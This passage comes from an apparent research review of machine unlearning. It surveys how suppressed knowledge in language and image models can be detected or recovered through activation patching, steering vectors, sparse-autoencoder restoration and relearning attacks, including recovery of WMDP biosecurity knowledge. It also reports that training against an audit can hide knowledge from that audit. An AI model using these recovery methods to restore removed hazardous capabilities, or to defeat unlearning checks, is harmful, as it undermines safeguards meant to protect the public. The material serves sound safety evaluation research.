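Lee and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to say "I don't know" and had apparently forgotten that an invented author wrote historical fiction. They first used a logit lens, which passes intermediate activations directly to the model's output layer, and by that measure the fact was 80% erased. But at layer 13 of the patching test, the retain model's activations caused a drop of 1.299 and the unlearned model's only 0.299, so the layer had lost about 23% of the information. The overall UDS was 0.209. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations into a form that the output layer couldn't decode directly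 but the original model's remaining layers could.

In a wider comparison, UDS was better than 19 other measures at distinguishing 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUC of 0.971. UDS also showed that a single treatment can work unevenly. In one model trained on "I don't know" answers, the average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answer.

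*TULIP* (2026) identifies a general weakness of patching. If the receiving model knows the fact, its later layers may complete the answer from a cue alone, so success doesn't prove that the copied activation contained the fact. The retain-model baseline in UDS reduces this problem, because cues also present in the retain model don't count as remaining knowledge. *TULIP* uses a cleaner test by patching into a model that never learned the fact.

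### Restoring a class with a sparse autoencoder

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers. They took a classifier pretrained on a large collection of images and fine-tuned it on two smaller ones, then used twelve methods to make it forget birds in one and gas pumps in the other. To restore these classes, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

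The researchers first chose features that were active mainly for the target class. As a check, they switched these off in the original model. Accuracy on the target class fell by 83 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer and the collection, while accuracy on other classes changed by less than one point. They then ran each image through both the original and the unlearned model, and changed each chosen feature to

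h_unlearned + α (h_original − h_unlearned).

Setting α to 1 would copy the original value. The experiments used 10, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one would become 15.5. After restoration at layer 10, the latest layer tested, eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% accuracy on the forgotten class in both collections. The table shows accuracy before and after restoration at this layer for six of the methods.

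| Method | How it unlearns | Bird | Gas pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Fine-tunes the pretrained model without the class | 0% → 99.4% | 0% → 99.0% |
| Random labels | Trains on wrong labels for the class | 0% → 100% | 0% → 99.8% |
| SCRUB | Trains the outputs away from the original model's | 6.0% → 100% | 0% → 95.9% |
| SSD | Shrinks selected weights | 1.3% → 48.3% | 0% → 38.6% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent teacher on the class | 9.5% → 0% | 0.2% → 1.2% |
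| EU-K | Resets layers and trains them again | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress a class without deleting it. The recovery of "bird" in the Retrain model complicates this conclusion, because that model never trained on a picture with that label in the smaller collection. Jang and colleagues attribute the recovery to features from pretraining, which is plausible but doesn't explain how the model connected those features to the output for "bird". Part of the recovery probably comes from the test itself, which brings in values from a model that can recognize the class and amplifies them well beyond their normal range.

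The 0% for EU-K is also ambiguous because EU-K resets only the last layers. Features for birds may survive in the earlier layers with nothing left to connect them to the label. The result is therefore better evidence of whether the later layers can still use a feature than of whether the network has deleted it. The researchers advise caution because sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

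### Steering with a vector from other facts

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) built one for models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors in one of five languages and then unlearned 1% of those authors. The unlearning trained the models to prefer "I don't know" over the true answer.

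In Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning worked well when the language stayed the same. A model trained in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the chosen authors, and unlearning in English cut that score by 90 points. Unlearning the same facts in Chinese cut it by only 7 points, so most of the knowledge was still accessible in English.

To reverse the unlearning, the researchers made an auxiliary model by unlearning a different group of authors. They compared its activations with those of the model before any unlearning, on the same English questions about that other group. The average difference at each layer, scaled to length one, gave a vector g. They then changed the activations h of the model under test to

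h − α‖h‖g

at three consecutive layers. With α at 0.5, the setting for English and Chinese, the shift was half as long as the activation itself. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Although the vector came only from English questions, it also brought back answers in the other languages, Chinese in particular. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

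This is good evidence of blocking, since neither the vector nor the random control contained the forgotten answers. The percentages are upper bounds, however, because the researchers tuned the strength and number of layers on the forgotten questions. Building the vector also requires the model from before unlearning, and an attacker who had that model could get the answers from it directly. The method is therefore more useful as a diagnostic than as a realistic attack.

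Like the tests of UDS, this experiment used facts that the model learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning is harder to undo for such facts than for facts from pretraining, so the results may not apply directly to hazardous knowledge.

### Forecasting what will return

If activations show how close a fact is to being expressed, they might also predict how easily further training will bring it back. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this with a score called J-Access. They use the average effect of a small change at a middle layer on later layers to translate intermediate activations into scores for possible words. A fact counts as accessible if a word associated with it ranks among the top ten. The audit looks only at questions where the model doesn't say such a word, and compares the share A of accessible facts with two reference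 models:

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retain) / (A_original − A_retain).

A score of 0 means the unlearned model's share equals that of the retain model, which never learned the facts, and a score of 1 means it equals the original model's. If the shares are 40% for the unlearned model, 10% for the retain model and 60% for the original, the score is 0.6.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 public models treated with eight unlearning methods, again on TOFU. In 85% of them, the target facts were more accessible than in the retain model, and the median score was 0.69. Models with higher J-Access scores also tended to have shallower erasure as measured by UDS, with a rank correlation of −0.72.

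They then trained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the retain model the same training and subtracted its gains. Models with higher J-Access scores recovered more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). The correlation with recovery averaged 0.45 within each unlearning method, so differences between methods don't fully explain it. It was only 0.18 among models that had already passed the usual behavioural test, which are the ones a developer would most want to check.

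J-Access could not predict which facts would return. Its AUC for individual facts was 0.504, and adding it to other predictors improved them by 0.0002. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route shared by many facts. J-Access may measure how disrupted that route is, while the details of the later training determine which facts return.

Lowering J-Access also did not make the models forget more. When Song and colleagues added a penalty on accessibility to the unlearning loss, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after further training rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. UDS barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. In contrast, when models unlearned with gradient difference, an ordinary method, had a UDS of 0.97, their J-Access was 0.09 and only 2.5% of the facts returned. Training against an audit can thus hide knowledge from it, so the audit is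 no longer a useful check.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look at the arrangement of many activations instead of searching for particular words. They ask a question about, say, Harry Potter, replace the name with an anonymous one, and subtract the second activation from the first. If the model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across questions. If it doesn't, they should scatter. For vectors of length one, the average squared distance between them is

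2 − 2 × average cosine similarity,

so an average similarity of 0.9 gives a scatter of 0.2, and a similarity of 0 gives 2.

In ten models, the differences scattered far less for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, with an average gap of 1.2 on this scale. Peleg and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap for each measure, though always using the layer 80% of the way through the network also worked. A more serious problem is that the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors because each author has only 20 questions. The directions might scatter across these authors even if the model knew them all. Measuring the same model before and after it learned about the authors would show whether the scatter comes from missing knowledge or from mixing several authors.

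After unlearning, scatter had no consistent relationship with recovery. Across about 45 treated models, more scatter went with less recovery when the prompt contained examples (a rank correlation of −0.51). But a related measure of spread correlated positively with the success of steering attacks (0.48), and another with the success of automated searches for adversarial prompts (0.45). Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples need one coherent direction to work, while the other attacks benefit from more directions, but they haven't tested this. For now, developers can't treat high scatter as a sign that a model is safe.

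The table sets out what each kind of result supports.

| Measurement | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with controls | The activations carry the information on these prompts, whether or not the model uses it | This probe failed at this layer on these prompts |
| Test of linear guardedness | No linear predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss; nonlinear readers may succeed, and the weights may be unchanged | Some linear predictor can still use the activations |
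| Patching into the original model | The activations hold enough for the original's later layers to produce the answer | The activations help no more than those of a model that never learned the fact; other prompts may differ |
| Sparse-autoencoder restoration | The later layers can still turn the original model's features into the class | The later layers can't do so, but earlier ones may still hold the features |
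| Steering with a vector from other facts | Answers that return beyond the random control were in the weights | This vector at this strength did not undo the block |
| J-Access | A high score means the model will probably relearn more, and faster | A low score suggests slower relearning, unless training targeted the score; it certifies no individual fact |
| Scatter of activation differences | A tight cluster is consistent with knowledge of the subject | Wide scatter is consistent with ignorance, but also with several subjects or with a model open to some attacks |

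## What follows when knowledge returns after a little training?

If a model regains lost knowledge after further training, and that training could not have taught it the knowledge, then the knowledge was still in its weights. The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a model has stopped giving 1948 as the WHO's founding year, and a researcher trains it on a text that mentions the year. If the model then answers correctly, the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the training restored access to the old knowledge or taught the year again.

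A relearning test measures how much lost knowledge returns when a researcher trains the treated model further, and how much training that takes. The simplest version trains on the forgotten material itself and counts the steps until it returns. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps separate hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, an edited model regained a planted secret after one step of training on that secret. The paper concludes that the edit had not removed the secret, which is supported by the fact that a probe could still read it from the activations. The single step would not be enough evidence on its own, since a model can also learn something new very quickly.

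### Ruling out new learning

Researchers can leave the tested knowledge out of the training. For example, they can train on other facts that the model unlearned at the same time, as long as these don't give away the tested ones. If a single mechanism hides all the facts, making some accessible again may expose the rest. Researchers can also train on something unrelated, as in the image-model experiments on concept resurgence, though this may not affect whatever is hiding the knowledge.

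A further check is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model then scores 45% and the treated model scores 70%, the training could account for 45%, but the other 25 points must come from something else. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) combined this check with harmless training data. They made image classifiers unlearn particular examples and then trained them only on the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a classifier trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%.

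With a comparison model, researchers can even train on the forgotten material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one improved much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something its weights had kept.

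### Testing on facts the training left out

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning with facts that can't be inferred from one another. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. An attacker who has the resulting weights and the facts in T then trains the model on T and tests it on V. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, so if training on the first date brings back the second, the second was still in the weights.

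They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, left after a strict filter for shared information | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random names paired with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

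Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits (628 facts) formed T, and the fifth formed V. The researchers ran every test with two choices of V and averaged the results. Most experiments applied gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format.

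The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T.

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format might improve its score too. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. It stayed high even when unlearning was strong enough to damage the model. In one test on Years, RMU cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, yet training on T still restored much of the accuracy on V. Training also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

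The formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so the rates look somewhat higher than they should. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 61.6%, which gives a rate of 88%. With four options, random guessing would score 25% and still give a rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the 88% to 81%. This modest adjustment doesn't change the main conclusion that these methods hid most of the facts without removing them.

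### When the facts did not return

Random Birthdays gave the opposite result for two of the methods. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but it remained high after RMU. Accuracy on V must also have been below 35% for those two methods, because no model can score above 100%. A Llama model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same training. The test therefore gave almost no evidence that the birthdays were still in the model after either of the two methods.

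This result depended on a small correction to the data. An earlier version of the dataset listed a few names twice with different birthdays, and with that version the test did recover the information. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the error, and most of the recovery disappeared once they fixed it. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those made in pretraining.

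The test might also be bad at finding hidden birthdays. To check, the researchers planted some where the unlearning could not reach them. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. Other people's birthdays served as the retain set, so the model had to hide the answers for particular people rather than for birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Training on T brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, which makes removal a more plausible explanation for the earlier result. But Deeb and Roger caution that hiding that arises naturally may behave differently from the hiding they created.

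They also fine-tuned a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning less effective. After searching a wider range of training settings than they used elsewhere, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A relearning test that tries only a few settings can therefore miss knowledge that a more persistent attacker would find. Searching more settings takes a lot of compute, and even a thorough search can't prove that the knowledge has been removed.

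Later work has applied the test to newer methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that a small rise in accuracy can be misleading when models start from different scores. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has regained less than one that goes from 30% to 60%, but both end up with the same accuracy. The paper therefore compares models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning. In that comparison, the attacker recovered less when the paper's own addition was used with existing methods.

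### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may be able to restore forgotten knowledge without having any of the forgotten facts. In 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public text about related subjects could be enough, which they called benign relearning. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP's material on biology and cybersecurity, then trained it on general passages that contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 scored the model's written replies to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. In one set of experiments, unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67, and training on the general passages raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the average fell to 1 and then rose to 5.08.

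These scores measured how relevant a reply was to the question. The unlearned models often wrote very poor text, so some of the rise may reflect a return to fluent writing. Tests for a particular name are more convincing. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter, Hu and colleagues trained it on excerpts that left out every sentence mentioning Hermione Granger, and it could name her again. They did the same with the titles of invented books in TOFU. When the unlearning was light, the missing names returned more than 70% of the time, but they became harder to recover with further unlearning.

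Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the retraining text is related to the forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades relearning texts by relevance, found that more closely related texts brought back more of the material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noted that the benchmark's sets of texts differed in size, so the more relevant sets could also have involved more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. Meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about the character did.

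They then tested whether the form of a sentence matters more than its subject. A model that had unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors was tested on their full names. One relearning set contained other facts about the same authors, such as their awards. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors. In one comparison after gradient ascent, training on the facts about the same authors restored none of the names, while training on the name questions about different authors restored them within a few steps.

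As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had never learned about the ten authors, and it never produced any of their names. The relearning sets therefore didn't contain the answers, and the unlearned model must have had them already. This result also creates a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A company can reject training data about a forbidden subject, but it would struggle to screen out questions that resemble that data only in form.

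Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning prevented the names from returning. But the relearning set kept its original wording, so it matched the forget set less closely than before. The names may be gone, or the test may no longer match what the model unlearned.

### When the test teaches the answers

Relearning tests can create the recovery they are supposed to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, a model that predates the TOFU benchmark and could not have known its invented authors. They trained it on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option, even when they concern different people. For instance,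 correct options might be more detailed than wrong ones.

This differs from the 0% in Yoon and colleagues' control because their test required the model to write out a full name. A model can learn to spot a likely answer among four options, but practicing with other names won't teach it to write "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Written answers that can't be guessed are therefore better for relearning tests. Deeb and Roger's results for pretraining facts are more open to this objection because they come from multiple-choice questions, and it is hard to obtain a comparison model that never saw those facts. The birthday control shows that their design can keep such learning small, but it tested only birthdays.

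Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues first took the model's most probable answer letter as its answer, and relearning brought accuracy back to roughly the original level. Recovery was much weaker, especially for models treated with NPO, when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead.

They extend the argument to adversarial prompts, which could smuggle in answers too. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to

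100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

WMDP has about 1,300 biology questions, and naming one option out of four takes 2 bits. Giving the right answer to 55% of them would take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits,

so the prompt has enough room. But room for the answers doesn't show that they are in the prompt. In the attack that Feng and colleagues discuss, the researchers had optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions. Any answers to the other questions would have had to come from the models used in the search.

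Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set, and its score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless texts are very unlikely to contain the answers to several hundred questions about hazardous biology, so the model probably had the knowledge already, and the training could have restored its ability to handle the questions.

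### Three tests on the same six models

A small independent project from 2026 compared three tests on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different unlearning method. The original model answered 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, while the treated versions scored between about 26% and 35%.

One test removed the refusal direction from the activations to check whether refusal was hiding the knowledge. This was possible in only one version, which had been treated with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not improve, and the statistical uncertainty left room for a gain of at most 1.4 points. Refusal was therefore not what blocked the knowledge in that version. The others could not be tested, either because the project found no direction that cleanly controlled refusal or because the model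 was too damaged.

Another test removed a direction that captured the difference between the original and treated models' activations on hazardous text. The remaining test fine-tuned the treated models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with no biology. The table gives the scores in percent. Starting scores varied slightly between tests, and the first column shows those from the arithmetic test. IDK-AP trains a model to say "I don't know".

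| Method | WMDP biology, treated | After the activation edit | After arithmetic training | MMLU before and after arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | No confirmed recovery | 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
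| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | No confirmed recovery | 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |

For RMU, training on arithmetic word problems closed 92% of the gap to the original model, although general knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell slightly. Word problems can't teach virology or the patterns in WMDP's answer options, so this result avoids the main objection to Deeb and Roger's design and points to the same conclusion about RMU.

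The gradient-difference model is harder to interpret because its MMLU score more than doubled. The project treats this as a general repair of a broken model rather than a specific return of forgotten biology. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that the knowledge was removed. Training on arithmetic could not have taught the model the biology answers, so much of what it needed to reach 54.1% was presumably still in its weights.

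Training on unrelated material doesn't always bring the knowledge back. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested related methods of redirecting activations, found that a few examples close to the forgotten subject restored the knowledge fully, while irrelevant examples did not.

The project also examined the models' written explanations to check whether they had reasons for their recovered answers or had only picked the correct letter. For questions whose answers had changed after the activation edit, sound reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or didn't support it. Part of this came from a general weakness in the models' explanations, since only 63% and 60% were sound even for answers that had been correct throughout. The samples were small. An even smaller check after the arithmetic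 training found a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which group each one came from.

What counts as recovery depends on the question being asked. If the model picks correct multiple-choice answers more often than a suitable control does, that is enough to show that unlearning did not remove the knowledge. But someone who wants to misuse the model needs it to write out and explain its answers, and this ability seems to return less easily. Hu and colleagues likewise found that an RMU model soon answered multiple-choice questions again, but they could not get it to complete sentences effectively.

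### What slow relearning proves

Slow relearning shows that a particular kind of training is costly for an attacker, not that the knowledge is absent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that information and relearning speed can come apart completely. In one of their examples, the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model predicts ax. With a set to 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

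½(a − 1)²,

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. A training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and every prediction is correct. The model had no information about the answer and still learned it in one step.

Two sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs and still relearn at very different speeds. Rosati and colleagues also trained a small language model on a task and then scrubbed the task from its internal representations. The scrubbed model took an average of 252 steps to relearn it, whereas a version that had never trained on the task learned it in about 75. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained version was also worse at the tasks the model was meant to keep. But if a model that never had the knowledge can learn faster than a scrubbed one, slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

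*UNO* (2025) gave the same further training to image generators that had unlearned a class and to ones retrained without it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model produced more, so knowledge of the forgotten class was evidently still in the weights. The unlearned MNIST models may have kept that knowledge too, behind a block that resisted the further training.

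A damaged model can also look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on WMDP in 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while some others regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

The best a method can do on a relearning test is match a model that never had the knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes close in one case. The researchers applied a modified form of NPO, then trained the model on a tenth of its forget set and measured how easily the start of an answer brought out the rest. The results stayed close to those of a model trained only on the retain set. This is much better evidence of removal than slow relearning alone, but it covers only the kind and amount of training that the researchers tried.

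## Why does later training tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it?

Later training tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it because hiding it is usually enough to meet the training objective. A small change can stop a model from giving an answer, and the loss terms that protect its other abilities discourage larger changes. Researchers have offered four overlapping explanations: fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper over old abilities, it disables a retrieval route that many facts share, it barely moves the weights, and features overlap so much that deleting one harms another. The most direct evidence comes from networks small enough to inspect completely, and nobody knows how well those findings apply to large language models.

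### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its single hidden neuron computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two outputs. "Both" equals wh, where the output weight w starts at 1, and "either" equals x₁ + x₂ − h.

Suppose a developer wants the network to lose "both" and keep "either", and lets training change w and the hidden neuron. When both inputs are 1, the loss is

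½(wh)² + ½(1 − h)².

The first term penalises the "both" output, and the second penalises errors in "either". The loss is zero only if h = 1 and w = 0. The ideal solution therefore switches off one output weight and leaves the neuron that detects "both" unchanged. Anyone who reads h still gets the answer, and setting w back to 1 restores the output.

The result is different if the network has no "either" output to preserve. Gradient descent in very small steps then lowers h faster than w, because it changes all three numbers that determine h: the two input weights and the constant −1. The quantity w² − h²/3 stays at 2/3 throughout, so training ends with h = 0 and w ≈ 0.82. The neuron is still easy to restore, because its input weights have fallen only from 1 to 2/3 and its constant from −1 to −4/3. Resetting the constant to −1 makes the neuron respond again when both inputs are 1, and only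 then, at a third of its old strength.

### A wrapper over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, introduced the term "wrapper" for a small change of this kind. With a wrapper, fine-tuning learns a simple function g that acts on the output of f, an ability from pretraining. The model then computes g(f(x)) for an input x, and f stays intact.

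In their main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to count letters in strings. Some of the models almost always counted the letter a during this training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred once more than a, so a model could succeed by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (small training steps), the models gave wrong answers when asked to count a. But removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved their count of a and worsened their count of b. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the activations.

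Retraining the models to count a restored the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A model that had originally learned to count b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so for these models the pruning and probing results are better evidence of a wrapper than the speed of recovery is.

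In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With one fine-tuning method, 12% of stories had a twist at the start of this retraining and 56% after 30 steps. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each may come from only 16 stories. However, the training losses also suggest that fine-tuning hid the ability instead of erasing it, because the fine-tuned models' losses fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

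The wrapper was less clear at a higher learning rate, where probes found less of the old ability in models that had rarely seen b in pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune at a much lower learning rate than they use in pretraining, which may be one reason old abilities survive.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after multilingual unlearning. The activations changed little in the first two-thirds of the layers, though somewhat more for Chinese, and diverged sharply after that. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. The last part of a model, which turns its internal representation into words, can remove almost all information about a fact from the output, while the amount in the representation depends only on the earlier layers. Training can therefore meet an objective based on outputs by hiding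 the fact, although it could also change the earlier layers.

### A retrieval route that many facts share

The wrapper account doesn't explain why training on some forgotten facts brings back others. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the answer in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Such a layer computes

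M = m W_V,

where the rows of W_V are "value vectors" that hold content, and m is a list of coefficients that set how much of each vector the layer adds. Suppose one value vector raises the score of "1948" by 3 points when its coefficient is 1. If unlearning lowers the coefficient to 0.1, the vector adds only 0.3 points, although its content is the same.

Hong and colleagues made Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They then restored one component of the original model at a time, usually across five consecutive layers, and calculated

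recovery = 1 − (repaired model's distance from the original / unlearned model's distance from the original),

with distances measured between the models' scores for the next tokens.

| What the researchers restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Outputs of attention layers, from the middle of the network onwards | Above 0.3 in one setting and 0.4 in another |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
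| Coefficients and attention outputs | Above 0.9 at the peak |

They conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge and leaves the stored knowledge in place. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Restoring the value vectors can do little while their coefficients remain wrong, so the first row doesn't prove that unlearning left the vectors intact. The restored coefficients came from a model that still knew the answers, and near the output they may largely determine which words the model produces. The high recovery shows that the last layers can still express the answer, but the coefficients may have supplied the fact itself.

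Other evidence makes a shared route more plausible. In Hong and colleagues' tests, answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers to the target questions as unlearning progressed. In their relearning experiments, Yoon and colleagues compared how strongly unlearning suppressed the standard phrasing of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", with how strongly it suppressed the name that followed. As unlearning went on, the suppression shifted increasingly toward the phrasing. Questions about other authors' names use the same phrasing, so training on them can reopen the route to the forgotten names. When the researchers varied the wording of the forget set, unlearning suppressed phrasing and names about equally.

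Later training may also hide knowledge by changing how a model processes the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods in three language models and found that they weakened the models' focus on key words in the prompt. Emphasising those words often recovered the knowledge without changing the weights.

If training usually disables shared retrieval components, directing it at the layers that look up individual facts should make relearning harder. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and a set of 1,567 athletes and their sports. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer and took the layers where accuracy rose rapidly to be the lookup layers. They then trained only these layers so that the models gave a wrong sport for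 chosen athletes. When they retrained the models on the correct sports for half of these athletes, the correct answers for the other half returned more slowly than when other sets of layers had been trained, or not at all.

By contrast, selecting components by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model, and it changed the components that extract answers more than those that look up facts. The comparison is a good test of the shared-route account and shows that fine-tuning can reach the stored facts if developers direct it there. But the method replaced one answer with another, and simple facts such as an athlete's sport may be easier to locate than knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

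### Small weight changes are enough

Unlearning often changes a model's weights only slightly, so a little more training may move them back. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their weights further. The classifiers also resisted better when models on the straight line between the original and unlearned weights performed badly. New methods designed to push the weights further from their original values improved resistance.

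Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the same question in two-layer networks whose knowledge they could read directly from the weights. Each network learned a logical formula, such as one with four clauses of four variables each, and had to answer yes if every variable in at least one clause was true. In the first layer, some neurons have large positive weights for the variables of one clause, and others suppress false positives. Each clause stands for one concept that a developer might want to erase.

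Researchers erased clauses from a network using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. In distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. They chose settings at which the resulting network missed the target clause every time but still recognised the others.

They then trained the networks for up to 60 more rounds and counted a clause as recovered when the network recognised at least 80% of its examples. The table gives the median number of rounds recovery took and the share of runs that failed. A cosine distance of 0 means the weights for the clause still point the same way as before erasure, and 1 means they are perpendicular to that direction.

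| Erasure method | Cosine distance from original | Trained on the target clause | Trained on other clauses, no shared variables | Trained on other clauses, some shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 7 | 37 (54% failed) | 25 (17% failed) |
| Task vector | 0.017 or less | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 6 (none failed) |
| Distillation | About 1 | 17 | All failed | 59 (94% failed) |

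When the other clauses share no variables with the target, they contain no information about it, so the target's return suggests that knowledge of it remained in the weights. A network that answered yes to everything would also pass the 80% threshold. But the distilled networks had the same further training and almost never passed, so it is less likely that the other networks passed this way.

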